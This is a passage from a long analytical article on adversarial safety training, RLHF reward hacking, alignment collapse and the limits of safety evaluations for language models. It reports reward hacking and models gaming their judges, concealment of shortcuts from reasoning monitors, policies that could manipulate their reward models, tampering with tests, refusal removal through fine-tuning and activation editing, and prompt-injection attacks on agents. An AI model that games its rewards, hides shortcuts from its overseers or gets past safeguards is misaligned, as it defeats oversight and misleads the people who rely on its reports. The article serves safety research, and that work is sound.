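The objection applies less strongly to Self-RedTeam, which uses a classifier instead of a quality score. If each part of the reward is worth one point, the attacker gets 2 for a harmful answer to a harmful request, −2 for a refusal, and 0 for gibberish, which is neither harmful nor a refusal. The attacker still gains by causing gibberish when the alternative is a refusal, but it earns more from a harmful answer.

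The attacker's and defender's rewards are sometimes only partly opposed. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the defender's reward on harmful requests falls as the attack succeeds, but the defender also earns a separate reward for being helpful on harmless requests. Without the second reward, it could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The Nash theorem of Liu and colleagues requires an attacker who will exploit any unsafe answer. A developer who gives the attacker another goal and still wants a guarantee has to rely on the stronger condition of Wen and colleagues, that the defender responds optimally to every prompt.

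### What AdvGame achieved

Paulus and colleagues trained two defenders, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The attacker for Qwen was another copy of Qwen. Llama refused to write attacks, so they used a version of it without refusals as its attacker. The original requests, some harmful and some harmless, came from WildJailbreak.

In each round, the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender answers each version twice. The judge discards versions that change the meaning. It then picks the better of the defender's two answers to each remaining version, and the better of the attacker's two versions. Training makes the chosen text more likely relative to the rejected text. The models that generate the text use a moving average of recent weights, which makes training more stable.

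GPT-4o, which had no role in the training, judged harm in the main tests. The first three columns below show the percentage of fixed-prompt attacks that succeeded. PAIR and GCG are automated attacks that adapt to the model, and here they use requests from HarmBench, a standard set. The last column shows how many harmless WildJailbreak prompts, worded to resemble attacks, the model answered.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | GCG | Harmless prompts answered |
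|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 69.9 |

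AdvGame had little effect on general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 71.8% for Qwen and fell from 69.3% to 69.1% for Llama. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the quality of answers to difficult requests, Qwen improved from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama from 33.6 to 41.0. Self-RedTeam lowered Llama's score on Arena-Hard to 13.6.

AdvGame's defence is weakest against attacks that differ from those in training. GCG uses unreadable text, which AdvGame's attacker does not generate in training, and it still succeeded about a quarter of the time on both models. DAN's success rate on the Llama model fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences, tested on the closely related Llama 3 8B, reduced DAN's success rate to 1% or less, but their Arena-Hard scores were only 4.4 to 22.1.

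The Llama model also refused or deflected about 30% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, up from about 1%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to its weaker attacker, which may not have produced enough difficult harmless prompts during training. The trouble was mainly with prompts that imitated attacks. On another test, whose harmless questions contain alarming words but do not imitate attacks, the share of questions the model answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%.

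Paulus and colleagues also repeated the Qwen training with an attacker that learned only to produce prompts in the right format, not to make them more effective. HarmBench attacks then succeeded 5.1% of the time instead of 4.7%, and WildJailbreak attacks 16.6% instead of 8.5%. If the defender were a lookup table and the training exact, the attacker's skill would make no difference. The result fits the argument about shared weights, but a skilled attacker may also help by showing the defender more kinds of prompts.

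In *MAGIC*, the corresponding comparison came out differently. The defended Qwen model was harder to attack when it trained against a frozen attacker than when the attacker kept learning, with attack success rates on WildJailbreak of 12.7% and 19.8%. But it also refused more often, answering only 81.2% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, compared with 94.5% with the learning attacker.

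The judge's scoring method made a larger difference in AdvGame than the attacker's training did. HarmBench attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time when the judge compared answers in pairs and 14.1% when it scored them one at a time. For WildJailbreak attacks, the rates were 8.5% and 30.8%. Rewards during training had looked better with one-at-a-time scoring, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit errors in the judge's scores.

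## Reward hacking: the trained policy as the follower, and sometimes as the leader

The AdvGame models seem to have learned to exploit errors in their judge's scores, although nobody set out to fool the judge. Any policy trained on a proxy reward can do the same. In the usual description of RLHF, the designer leads and writes the follower's payoff, so in theory the game has an exact solution. But the order of play can reverse when the designer retrains the reward model on the policy's answers.

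### The policy's best response to a reward

For a given prompt, let π_ref(*z*) be the probability that the reference model gives answer *z*, and let *r*(*z*) be the proxy reward for that answer. A policy π earns its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. Its best response has the same form as the best defender in AdvGame:

π\*(*z*) = π_ref(*z*) e^(*r*(*z*)/β) / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of π_ref(*z*) e^(*r*(*z*)/β) over all answers

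To derive this, replace π_ref(*z*) in the KL penalty with *Z*π\*(*z*)e^(−*r*(*z*)/β). The rewards cancel, and the policy's payoff becomes:

β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the only best response. Any other policy falls short of the best payoff by exactly β times its divergence from π\*.

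As in AdvGame, answers with higher rewards become more likely, but no answer's probability falls to zero. Game theorists use quantal response equilibrium to describe players who choose better options more often, but not always. Garrido-Merchán pairs this concept with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness.

Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. The reference model gives a vague answer with probability 0.90, a correct one with probability 0.09 and a confident false one with probability 0.01. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, in that order, because the reward model favors confident answers, but the true values are 0, 1 and −5. The table shows the best response for several KL weights, and what happens if the designer caps the reward at 1.

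| KL weight β | Probability of the false answer | Average proxy reward | Average true value | Average true value, reward capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 0.63 | −0.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 72.0% | 2.28 | −3.48 | 0.18 |

Without the cap, training raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value. No choice of β makes the trained policy better than the reference model here. When β is large, the true value changes by approximately the covariance between proxy and true value under the reference model, divided by β. This covariance is −0.065, so even slight optimization lowers the true value.

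Over-optimization usually improves results at first, and the example shows this too if the false answer is rarer. If its reference probability is lowered to 0.001 and the difference is added to the vague answer's, the average true value starts at 0.085, rises to 0.12 at β = 1 and falls to −0.68 at β = 0.5. A designer who stopped lowering β at 1 would see no sign of the fall.

### What a limit on the reward can guarantee

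The cap works because it removes the false answer's advantage over the correct one. Both now earn 1, so training makes them more likely by the same factor, and there is still one false answer for every nine correct ones. But if the reference model gave false answers a quarter as often as correct ones, making both more likely would lower the true value.

A bounded reward also limits how far the policy can move. If every reward lies between 0 and *B*, then *Z* lies between 1 and e^(*B*/β), so no answer can become more than e^(*B*/β) times as likely as before. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that the KL divergence grows at most in proportion to *B*/β.

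This gives the designer something that the fine-tuning defences lacked, an upper bound that holds whatever mistakes the reward model makes within its range. If the reference model gives harmful answers with total probability *q*, the best response gives them with probability at most:

*q*e^(*B*/β) / (1 − *q* + *q*e^(*B*/β))

For *q* = 1%, the bound is 2.7% when *B*/β is 1 and 60% when it is 5. The bound therefore gives little protection to a designer who wants large changes in behavior.

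Wang and colleagues ask which reward a designer should choose within such a bound. The leader in their model has learned a reward model from a user's preferences but may give the training algorithm a different one. In their example, a base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, using these values as the reward raises the probability of the neutral answer to 0.23. Exaggerating them to 0 and 3 raises it to 0.69, and the average value of the answers to the user rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

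Wang and colleagues prove that the best bounded reward gives *B* to answers the user values above a threshold and 0 to answers below it. Each prompt has its own threshold, equal to the average value that the resulting policy delivers. A designer can estimate the threshold by sampling answers from the base model. They tested the method by steering models during text generation, without retraining them. On average across their settings, GPT-4 judged the method's answers at least as good as each competing method's more than 66% of the time.

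The theorem treats the learned reward as the user's true utility, which matters in the example with three answers. With *B* = 1 and β = 1, the threshold for the proxy rewards is 0.28. The proxy rewards of the correct and false answers are both above it, so both answers earn 1. The optimal reward is therefore the same as the capped one, and the true value is 0.09. A designer who knew the true values would reward only the correct answer and get a true value of 0.17.

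The designer solves the game correctly but for the wrong utility, and the proxy's error matters more as *B* grows. At *B* = 3.5, the optimal reward treats both answers alike, and the average true value is 0.31. At *B* = 4, the threshold rises above 1, which is the proxy reward of the correct answer, so the optimal reward favors only the false answer and the average true value drops to −1.72.

### When the reward model learns from the policy

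A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those the developer used to train the reward model. In iterative RLHF, the developer therefore collects judgments of the current policy's answers, retrains the reward model on them, trains the policy further and repeats the cycle. This lets the policy influence its own future reward, because its answers become the reward model's training data.

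Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the policy as the leader in this loop and the reward model as the follower. This fits the rule that the slower player leads, because they assume the developer trains the reward model almost to convergence between policy updates. Other researchers had modeled the same loop in the opposite order, with the reward model on the outer level.

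Let θ be the policy's weights, φ the reward model's weights and *J*(θ, φ) the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty. Let φ\*(θ) be the reward model with the lowest error on answers written by policy θ. When θ changes, the policy's payoff changes at the rate:

∂*J*/∂θ + (∂*J*/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ)

Ordinary RLHF uses only ∂*J*/∂θ, the policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the other term the steering gradient. It measures how the policy's answers affect its average reward by changing the reward model. Together the two terms form a hypergradient, and the implicit function theorem gives dφ\*/dθ.

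Gauthier and colleagues then rewrite the steering gradient as an ordinary policy gradient with a bonus added to the reward for each answer. They compute the bonus by working out how the reward model's weights would change if the answer counted slightly more in its training data, and how much that change would raise the policy's average score. A policy that accounted for its influence on the reward model would maximize the proxy reward plus this bonus.

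Two other preference-learning methods use the name Stackelberg for different games. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), both players are policies, and the second answers after seeing the first one's answer. In Stackelberg game preference optimization (SGPO), the policy leads and the follower is an adversarial distribution of preferences, which represents possible errors in the preference data. Neither method models a policy that influences how a developer will retrain its reward model.

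### Alignment collapse with a one-number reward model

An invented example shows what ordinary training misses. A policy can write a short correct answer, with length 1 and true value 1, or a long wrong one, with length 3 and true value 0. The reward model has one parameter, φ, and scores an answer as φ times its length. After each round, the developer chooses the φ that minimizes the squared error between the scores and the true values of the policy's answers. There is no KL penalty.

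If the policy writes short answers 90% of the time, the best fit is φ = 0.5. Short answers then score 0.5 and long ones 1.5, so the ordinary policy gradient favors long answers. If φ stayed fixed, the average score would change at a rate of −1 as the share of short answers increased. But φ would rise with that share, which adds 3.33 and makes the true rate +2.33. A policy that took retraining into account would therefore write more short answers.

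The ordinary policy never does this. Whenever φ is positive, a long answer scores three times as much as a short one. Retraining lowers φ as the share of long answers grows, but it never makes short answers score higher. The process approaches the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which every answer is long and wrong and φ is zero. In the Stackelberg equilibrium with the policy as leader, all answers are short and correct, φ is 1 and the average score is 1.

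Gauthier and colleagues call such a failure alignment collapse. The policy exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting answers does not lead back to the Stackelberg equilibrium and may reinforce the errors. In the example, the reward model is too simple to represent the true scores. If it had a separate score for each kind of answer, it would learn to score short answers 1 and long ones 0, and ordinary training would work.

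Their own simulations support this. In one, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space, the true value peaks at one location, and the reward model is a small neural network. Under ordinary training, the policy moved towards the peak at first and then drifted away. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model had too little capacity to represent the true value, and a larger reward model could substantially improve the outcome. Using a larger reward model may therefore be a simpler remedy than foresight, though it is hard to tell whether a reward model is large enough to represent everything people want from an answer.

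### Foresighted policy optimization

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the missing term to the policy's objective. Computing it exactly would require inverting the reward model's Hessian, so they simplify it in three ways. They replace the inverse Hessian with the identity, use the reward model's current weights instead of its best response, and count only how training on an answer changes the score of that same answer. For a squared-error reward model, the correction for an answer with true value *U* is:

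−(*r* − *U*)‖∇*r*‖²

Here ∇*r* is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the reward model's weights. The correction lowers the reward of an overrated answer and raises the reward of an underrated one, in anticipation of what retraining will do.

But this formula contains the true value *U*, which the designer does not have. If γ is the weight of the correction and *s* = γ‖∇*r*‖², the corrected reward is (1 − *s*)*r* + *sU*. For *s* between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the proxy *r* and the true value, and at *s* = 1 it equals the true value. A policy trained on it should do better than one trained on the proxy alone, whether or not foresight helps.

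Gauthier and colleagues therefore also offer a version, called lookahead, that doesn't use the true value. It takes an answer's score from the latest reward model and adds the change since the previous version, multiplied by a weight. If the score fell from 2.0 to 1.8 and the weight is 5, the corrected reward is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. This assumes that the score will keep moving in the same direction, so it helps if retraining is bringing the reward model closer to the truth.

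They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and the algorithm fine-tuned it on the one with the highest corrected score. A fixed copy of the same model supplied the preferences they treated as true. After 500 rounds, a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

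| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% combines the effects of foresight and better information. The version with true preferences used them to choose among the eight answers, while ordinary RLHF used them only to train the reward model. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that gives ordinary RLHF the same preferences when it chooses.

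Lookahead FPO allows a fairer comparison, and its advantage is small. It won 30% of all comparisons and lost 25%. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The test covers only the variation between questions, so it does not show how much another training run would change the result.

### When foresight helps and when it teaches manipulation

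Gauthier and colleagues describe the foresighted policy as self-correcting, because it avoids answers that the reward model currently overrates. This is true if the reward model includes an adjustable constant and the developer fits the model by unpenalized least squares to labels on the policy's own answers. At the best fit, the average score equals the average label, since otherwise shifting the constant would reduce the error. Apart from the KL penalty, a policy that foresees the retraining therefore maximizes the average label.

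If the labels equal the true values, foresight leads the policy to do what the designer wants, even when the reward model is too simple to score individual answers correctly, but if people overrate some answers, it leads the policy to write those answers. In the example with short and long answers, suppose people give the long wrong answer a label of 2. A policy that writes only long answers then gets an average score of 2, compared with 1 for short ones, and retraining will never correct this. Gauthier and colleagues note that an answer earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model towards overestimating that answer's reward.

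The argument does not directly apply to reward models trained on comparisons between answers, because adding a constant to every score does not change which answer scores higher.

The timing of retraining also matters. In the Stackelberg game, the reward model has already adapted to the answers it scores, but in a real training loop it scores new answers after learning from old ones. Suppose that in the original example, with correct labels, the developer scores each batch with a reward model fitted to the previous batch. A policy that always writes short answers earns 1 per batch. A policy that alternates between batches of short and long answers earns 0 for each short batch and 3 for each long batch, because the preceding short batch raised φ to 1. Alternating therefore raises the average reward from 1 to 1.5 but lowers the average true value from 1 to 0.5.

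A policy trained to maximize its reward over many rounds could therefore learn to make the reward model score its answers more favorably and then exploit those scores. FPO is unlikely to teach this strategy, because its simplified correction ignores how one answer affects the scores of others. The correction omits part of the steering term that Gauthier and colleagues derive, but that part also creates much of the opportunity for manipulation.

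Their theory also requires the reward model to have a single best fit, which, as they acknowledge, does not hold for large neural networks in general. Many reward models can fit the same labeled answers and disagree about answers that nobody has labeled. The policy's choice of answers then affects which errors the labelers see. In the Llama experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained only the reward model's last part, the classification head. If this head is a single linear layer with a penalty on large weights, its loss has a unique minimum, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward models without one.

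Ordinary RLHF algorithms do not compute a steering gradient, so they do not train a policy to plan in this way. But a model may learn about its evaluators by other means. In examples of written reasoning published by OpenAI, a model considers whether hidden tests will run on its code after it submits its answer, and whether anyone will notice that it used a tool against instructions. Anticipating a test is different from influencing how a developer retrains a reward model, but both require some knowledge of the evaluator.

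### When training acts on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to check whether a model solved a task or took a shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) estimates what happens when training also acts on this reasoning. The estimate comes from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

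During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

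If the suspicious features track the number of shortcuts, these figures suggest that every 100 shortcuts at the start became roughly 126 by the end. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while shortcuts became more common.

The best-response formula can account for this change in proportions. If a shortcut earns the same reward whether or not the policy mentions it, except for a penalty *c* for mentioning it, training multiplies the odds of silence by e^(*c*/β). The observed odds rose by a factor of 4.5, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.5β. This is only an illustration, since the pressure may have taken another form and the run may not have reached a best response. But it shows that concealment requires no plan to deceive, because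 gradient descent favors silence when mentioning the shortcut lowers the reward.

Foresight could make concealment worse. Suppose the current reward model gives a shortcut 3 whether or not the policy mentions it. A human labeler gives the answer −5 if it mentions the shortcut, but is fooled and gives it 3 otherwise. An ordinary policy gradient with a fixed reward model favors neither version, because both score 3. A policy that takes the reward model's retraining into account would hide the shortcut, because only the disclosed version will lose its reward. If labelers could detect every shortcut, the same foresight would discourage both versions.

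If the developer leaves the written reasoning out of the reward, training puts less pressure on the policy to hide its shortcuts there. A penalty on the final answers may still affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

### Why this follower is easier to model than a human attacker

In RLHF, the developer's greatest advantage is timing, because the policy responds during training and the developer can examine the response before anyone uses it. If the policy turns out badly, the developer can discard it, change the reward and start again. Someone who retrains published weights, by contrast, responds after the release, so the developer has to predict the attack. The best-response premise matters less in RLHF, because the developer only needs to know what the policy it plans to release will do, not the worst policy that training could have produced.

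The developer also knows the follower's training budget, because it chooses the data, the learning rate and the number of training steps. But the policy can still produce answers the developer never considered. When it writes code, for example, it may find a way to alter the tests meant to check its work. The response-set premise therefore holds for the amount of training, but less reliably for what the policy can do with that training.

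Payoffs are also better known, since the developer writes the reward and does not have to guess what an attacker wants. A bug in the training code can still make the actual reward differ from the intended one, but an engineer can check for such bugs by reading the code and computing the reward for any answer.

With a fixed reward model and a KL penalty, each prompt has a unique best response, so ties do not arise. Shared weights complicate this, because different weights can come equally close to the best responses across all prompts. The developer's commitment also holds if the reward model stays fixed throughout the run. In iterative RLHF, the developer cannot promise a fixed reward, but it can commit to a retraining rule, such as having labelers recheck a random sample of the highest-scoring answers in every round.

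A developer who wants to predict the best response before training can estimate β log *Z*, the highest payoff any policy can reach, by averaging e^(*r*/β) over answers sampled from the reference model. The sample can miss rare answers with very high rewards, which are the ones that reward hacking exploits. In the example with three answers and β = 1, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of missing the false answer. If it does, the developer's estimate of the highest payoff will typically be about 0.15, when the true value is 0.30.

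The advantage over human attackers lasts only until training ends, because the reward is what the algorithm optimized, and the finished policy may behave in ways the reward never covered. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom recount an experiment at Anthropic in which models learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks and then also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. A developer who knew the coding reward exactly could have predicted the exploits, but could not have predicted the models' behavior on other tasks from the reward alone.

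## How these models mislead safety evaluations, and what a sound claim states

A developer can test the policy its training produced, but it has to estimate what an attacker will do after release. It bases that estimate on attacks it runs itself, and most shortcomings in those attacks make the model look safer than it is.

### Why weak simulated attacks make a model look safer

The highest harm a developer measures in its own simulated attacks is a lower bound on the worst-case harm, because a real attacker could run the same attacks or find better ones. It remains only a lower bound however many other simulated attacks fail.

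Suppose 2% of attack settings break a defence. A developer who tries 40 settings at random has a 45% chance of missing all of them, while an attacker who tries 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

Some errors make the evaluated model look less safe than it is. A judge model may count harmless answers as harmful, or the developer may run an attack that no real attacker would have the resources to run. The developer can correct the judge's errors by checking its verdicts by hand, but has no comparable way to correct for an attack that nobody tried.

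Choosing among defences by their simulated harm makes the problem worse. In this example, a developer has three models ready:

| Model | Simulated harm | True worst-case harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The developer sees only the first column of figures and picks C, the most dangerous of the three. A random choice would have given an average worst-case harm of 0.67.

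Simulated harm equals worst-case harm minus the gap, so a defence can lower it either by making the model safer or by widening the gap. If the gap were the same for every model, the developer would still choose the model with the lowest worst-case harm, even with a weak attack. But training against one particular attack tends to widen the gap, because it favours whatever stops that attack. Simulated harm is then a proxy that the developer can over-optimize, just as training a policy can over-optimize a reward model.

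Hossain and colleagues' tuning experiment fits this account, since defences tuned against a weak attack still failed against a full-strength one. In five of six cases, the tuned defences also reduced the model's general ability less than the default versions did. A developer who looked only at the weak attack and the capability test would usually have seen an improvement on both.

Selection also exaggerates safety when the errors are random. If ten models all have a true harm of 0.5 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the lowest of the ten measurements will be about 0.35 on average. Testing the chosen model again on new questions removes this error, but the developer needs new attacks to find out about the gap.

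### Why a flat training curve does not show an equilibrium

Developers who train an attacker and a defender together usually watch both players' rewards. When the curves level off, the training algorithm has stopped finding improvements, but some may still exist, so developers can mistake the plateau for an equilibrium.

Reinforcement learning can reward only the prompts that the attacker model writes. Suppose the attacker has settled on a style that succeeds 5% of the time. Another style would succeed 80% of the time, but the attacker produces it only once in a million prompts. Over 100,000 training prompts, there is a 90% chance that the better style never appears. If it doesn't, the attacker's success rate stays flat during training, and the developer reports it as 5%.

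A developer can test whether an attacker and defender have reached equilibrium by freezing the defender and training new attackers against it, starting from other models and using other search methods. If a new attacker does better against the defender than the original did, the pair was not in equilibrium. If none does, an equilibrium becomes more plausible, but the new attackers may all have missed the same attack. Steady average rewards don't establish equilibrium either, because they can occur while both players keep switching strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

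### Scores from before the attack

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights before and after an attack that removed their refusals. They fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful examples. On all but the largest model, they also removed refusals by deleting the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing, which requires no training.

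The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Altering the models hardly changed their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which was about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to get a rough measure of dangerous capability. At 5% compliance, this measure is 0.03 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, so size seems not to matter. At 95%, it is 0.52 and 0.81.

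Refusals hide what a model can do, so a developer might try to remove the ability itself. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model introduced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning stage. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

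Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code the attacker chooses. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

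The 90.5% and 81% scores were both measured before any attack. They show what the cuts did to the model, but not how quickly someone could restore the lost ability by training it on security tasks. An attacker can also use the model as it is, so the post-attack score is at least 81%. It could exceed 90.5%, because the ability had been rising with further training.

The limit of three attempts matters too. If all tasks were equally difficult and the attempts independent, the released model would reach 90.5% with a little over four attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more, but an attacker can easily make extra attempts when the target is a copy of a program on their own computer.

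Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, a more modest aim than making the model safe. It measured DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts moved Kimi from above this rival to below it. Fine-tuning could change that ranking. Moonshot could test this by training the cut and uncut versions on the same security tasks and comparing them after different amounts of training. If the cut version caught up within 100 steps, the cuts would offer little protection from a determined attacker.

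The released model is in any case good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic introduced in June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated computer networks, and no open-weight model had reached that level before.

### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found that most of the published prompt defences it examined failed against attackers who adapted to them, although most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues attribute the earlier confidence to testing on fixed collections of attacks. Developers had treated the results as evidence of resistance to attackers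 in general, but such tests measure resistance only to the attacks in the collection.

Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test on AI agents, which act through tools such as email or a database. An attacker can plant instructions in a document that the agent reads. The defence they tested, Progent, checks each of the agent's actions against rules kept outside the model. It reduced the success rate of a standard set of planted instructions from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack with the defence in mind, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

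This is encouraging, but the worst case is still at least 4.2%, since an attacker who knows the defence can also use the standard attacks. An attacker who knows the defence may still not find the best response to it. Narisetty and colleagues tried one attack template on a small model and leave open whether an automatically optimized attack would do better.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

A developer can also work only on the inner level of the bilevel problem, by treating the model it plans to publish as fixed and attacking it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights.

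They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning tools, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training software.

They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols that another model had added errors to. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or file to find hidden text.

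They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of external tests, the two models scored about the same on average.

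In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from problems largely unrelated to security, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field.

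Wallace and colleagues also asked what the release would add to the open models already available, which then included DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology. But before fine-tuning and without a browser, gpt-oss scored about the same as at least one other open model on most of the tests. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not advance the frontier much.

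The evaluators did not fine-tune the other models, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. This error alone makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. But any weakness in the attack on gpt-oss has the opposite effect, so the comparison could be wrong in either direction. Suppose the evaluators measure 60 for gpt-oss and 55 for a rival, an apparent increase of 5. If the true worst cases are 80 and 60, the release adds 20, but if they are 65 and 75, it adds nothing.

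The main objection to the study is that the evaluators' effort was limited too, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data was fairly small, their agents used simple tools, and they did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table lists eight as implemented.

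The review also left out attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would have classified the model as High, so an outsider cannot tell how much stronger an attack would have had to be to change the decision.

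The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on who the attackers are. If the evaluator searches harder than any real attacker could, the harm it finds is in practice an upper limit on the harm they could cause. In 2025, OpenAI's training software was probably better than what most people who downloaded the model could use. That advantage shrinks as methods spread, while the weights stay available, so the study's conclusion needs to be dated and retested.

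Another strength of the method is that nobody optimized the model against the attack. The selection effect in the three-model example therefore arises only if a developer uses the results to tune the next version and then reports the same test again.

### What a safety claim should state

"The model resists 1,000 steps of fine-tuning" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A sound claim would state:

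1. Who commits, to what, and what the attacker can see. A company might make the claim about one published set of weights, or about every version it will serve over the next year.
2. The attacker's budget, both in training steps or queries and in money. Steps describe the attack, and money indicates who can afford it.
3. Which attacks the developer kept out of training and tuning, and who chose them.
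4. Harm and capability at several budgets, including the point of greatest harm during each attack.
5. The results of the same attacks, with equally careful tuning, on an undefended model.
6. The worst result as well as the average.

The following invented figures show how such a report might look for an open-weight model. The developer did not use these attacks in training, and each step costs one cent.

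| Steps | Cost | Average harm, defended | Worst harm, defended | Capability after worst attack | Worst harm, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 2% | 2% | 60% | 3% |
| 100 | $1 | 5% | 12% | 59% | 85% |
| 1,000 | $10 | 15% | 48% | 57% | 90% |
| 10,000 | $100 | 40% | 88% | 55% | 91% |

A developer advertising this model could truthfully say that harm was only 15% after 1,000 steps. But an attacker who picked the best of the tested attacks would reach 48% for the same $10, with a model that was still nearly as capable as before. The last column shows that the defence raises the price of a model that answers at least 85% of harmful requests from about $1 to about $100.

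The average is still worth reporting. Hossain and colleagues use the average over malicious attacks to indicate how much an attacker would need to search. If the average is low and the maximum is high, an attacker must search for an effective attack, at least until someone publishes one.

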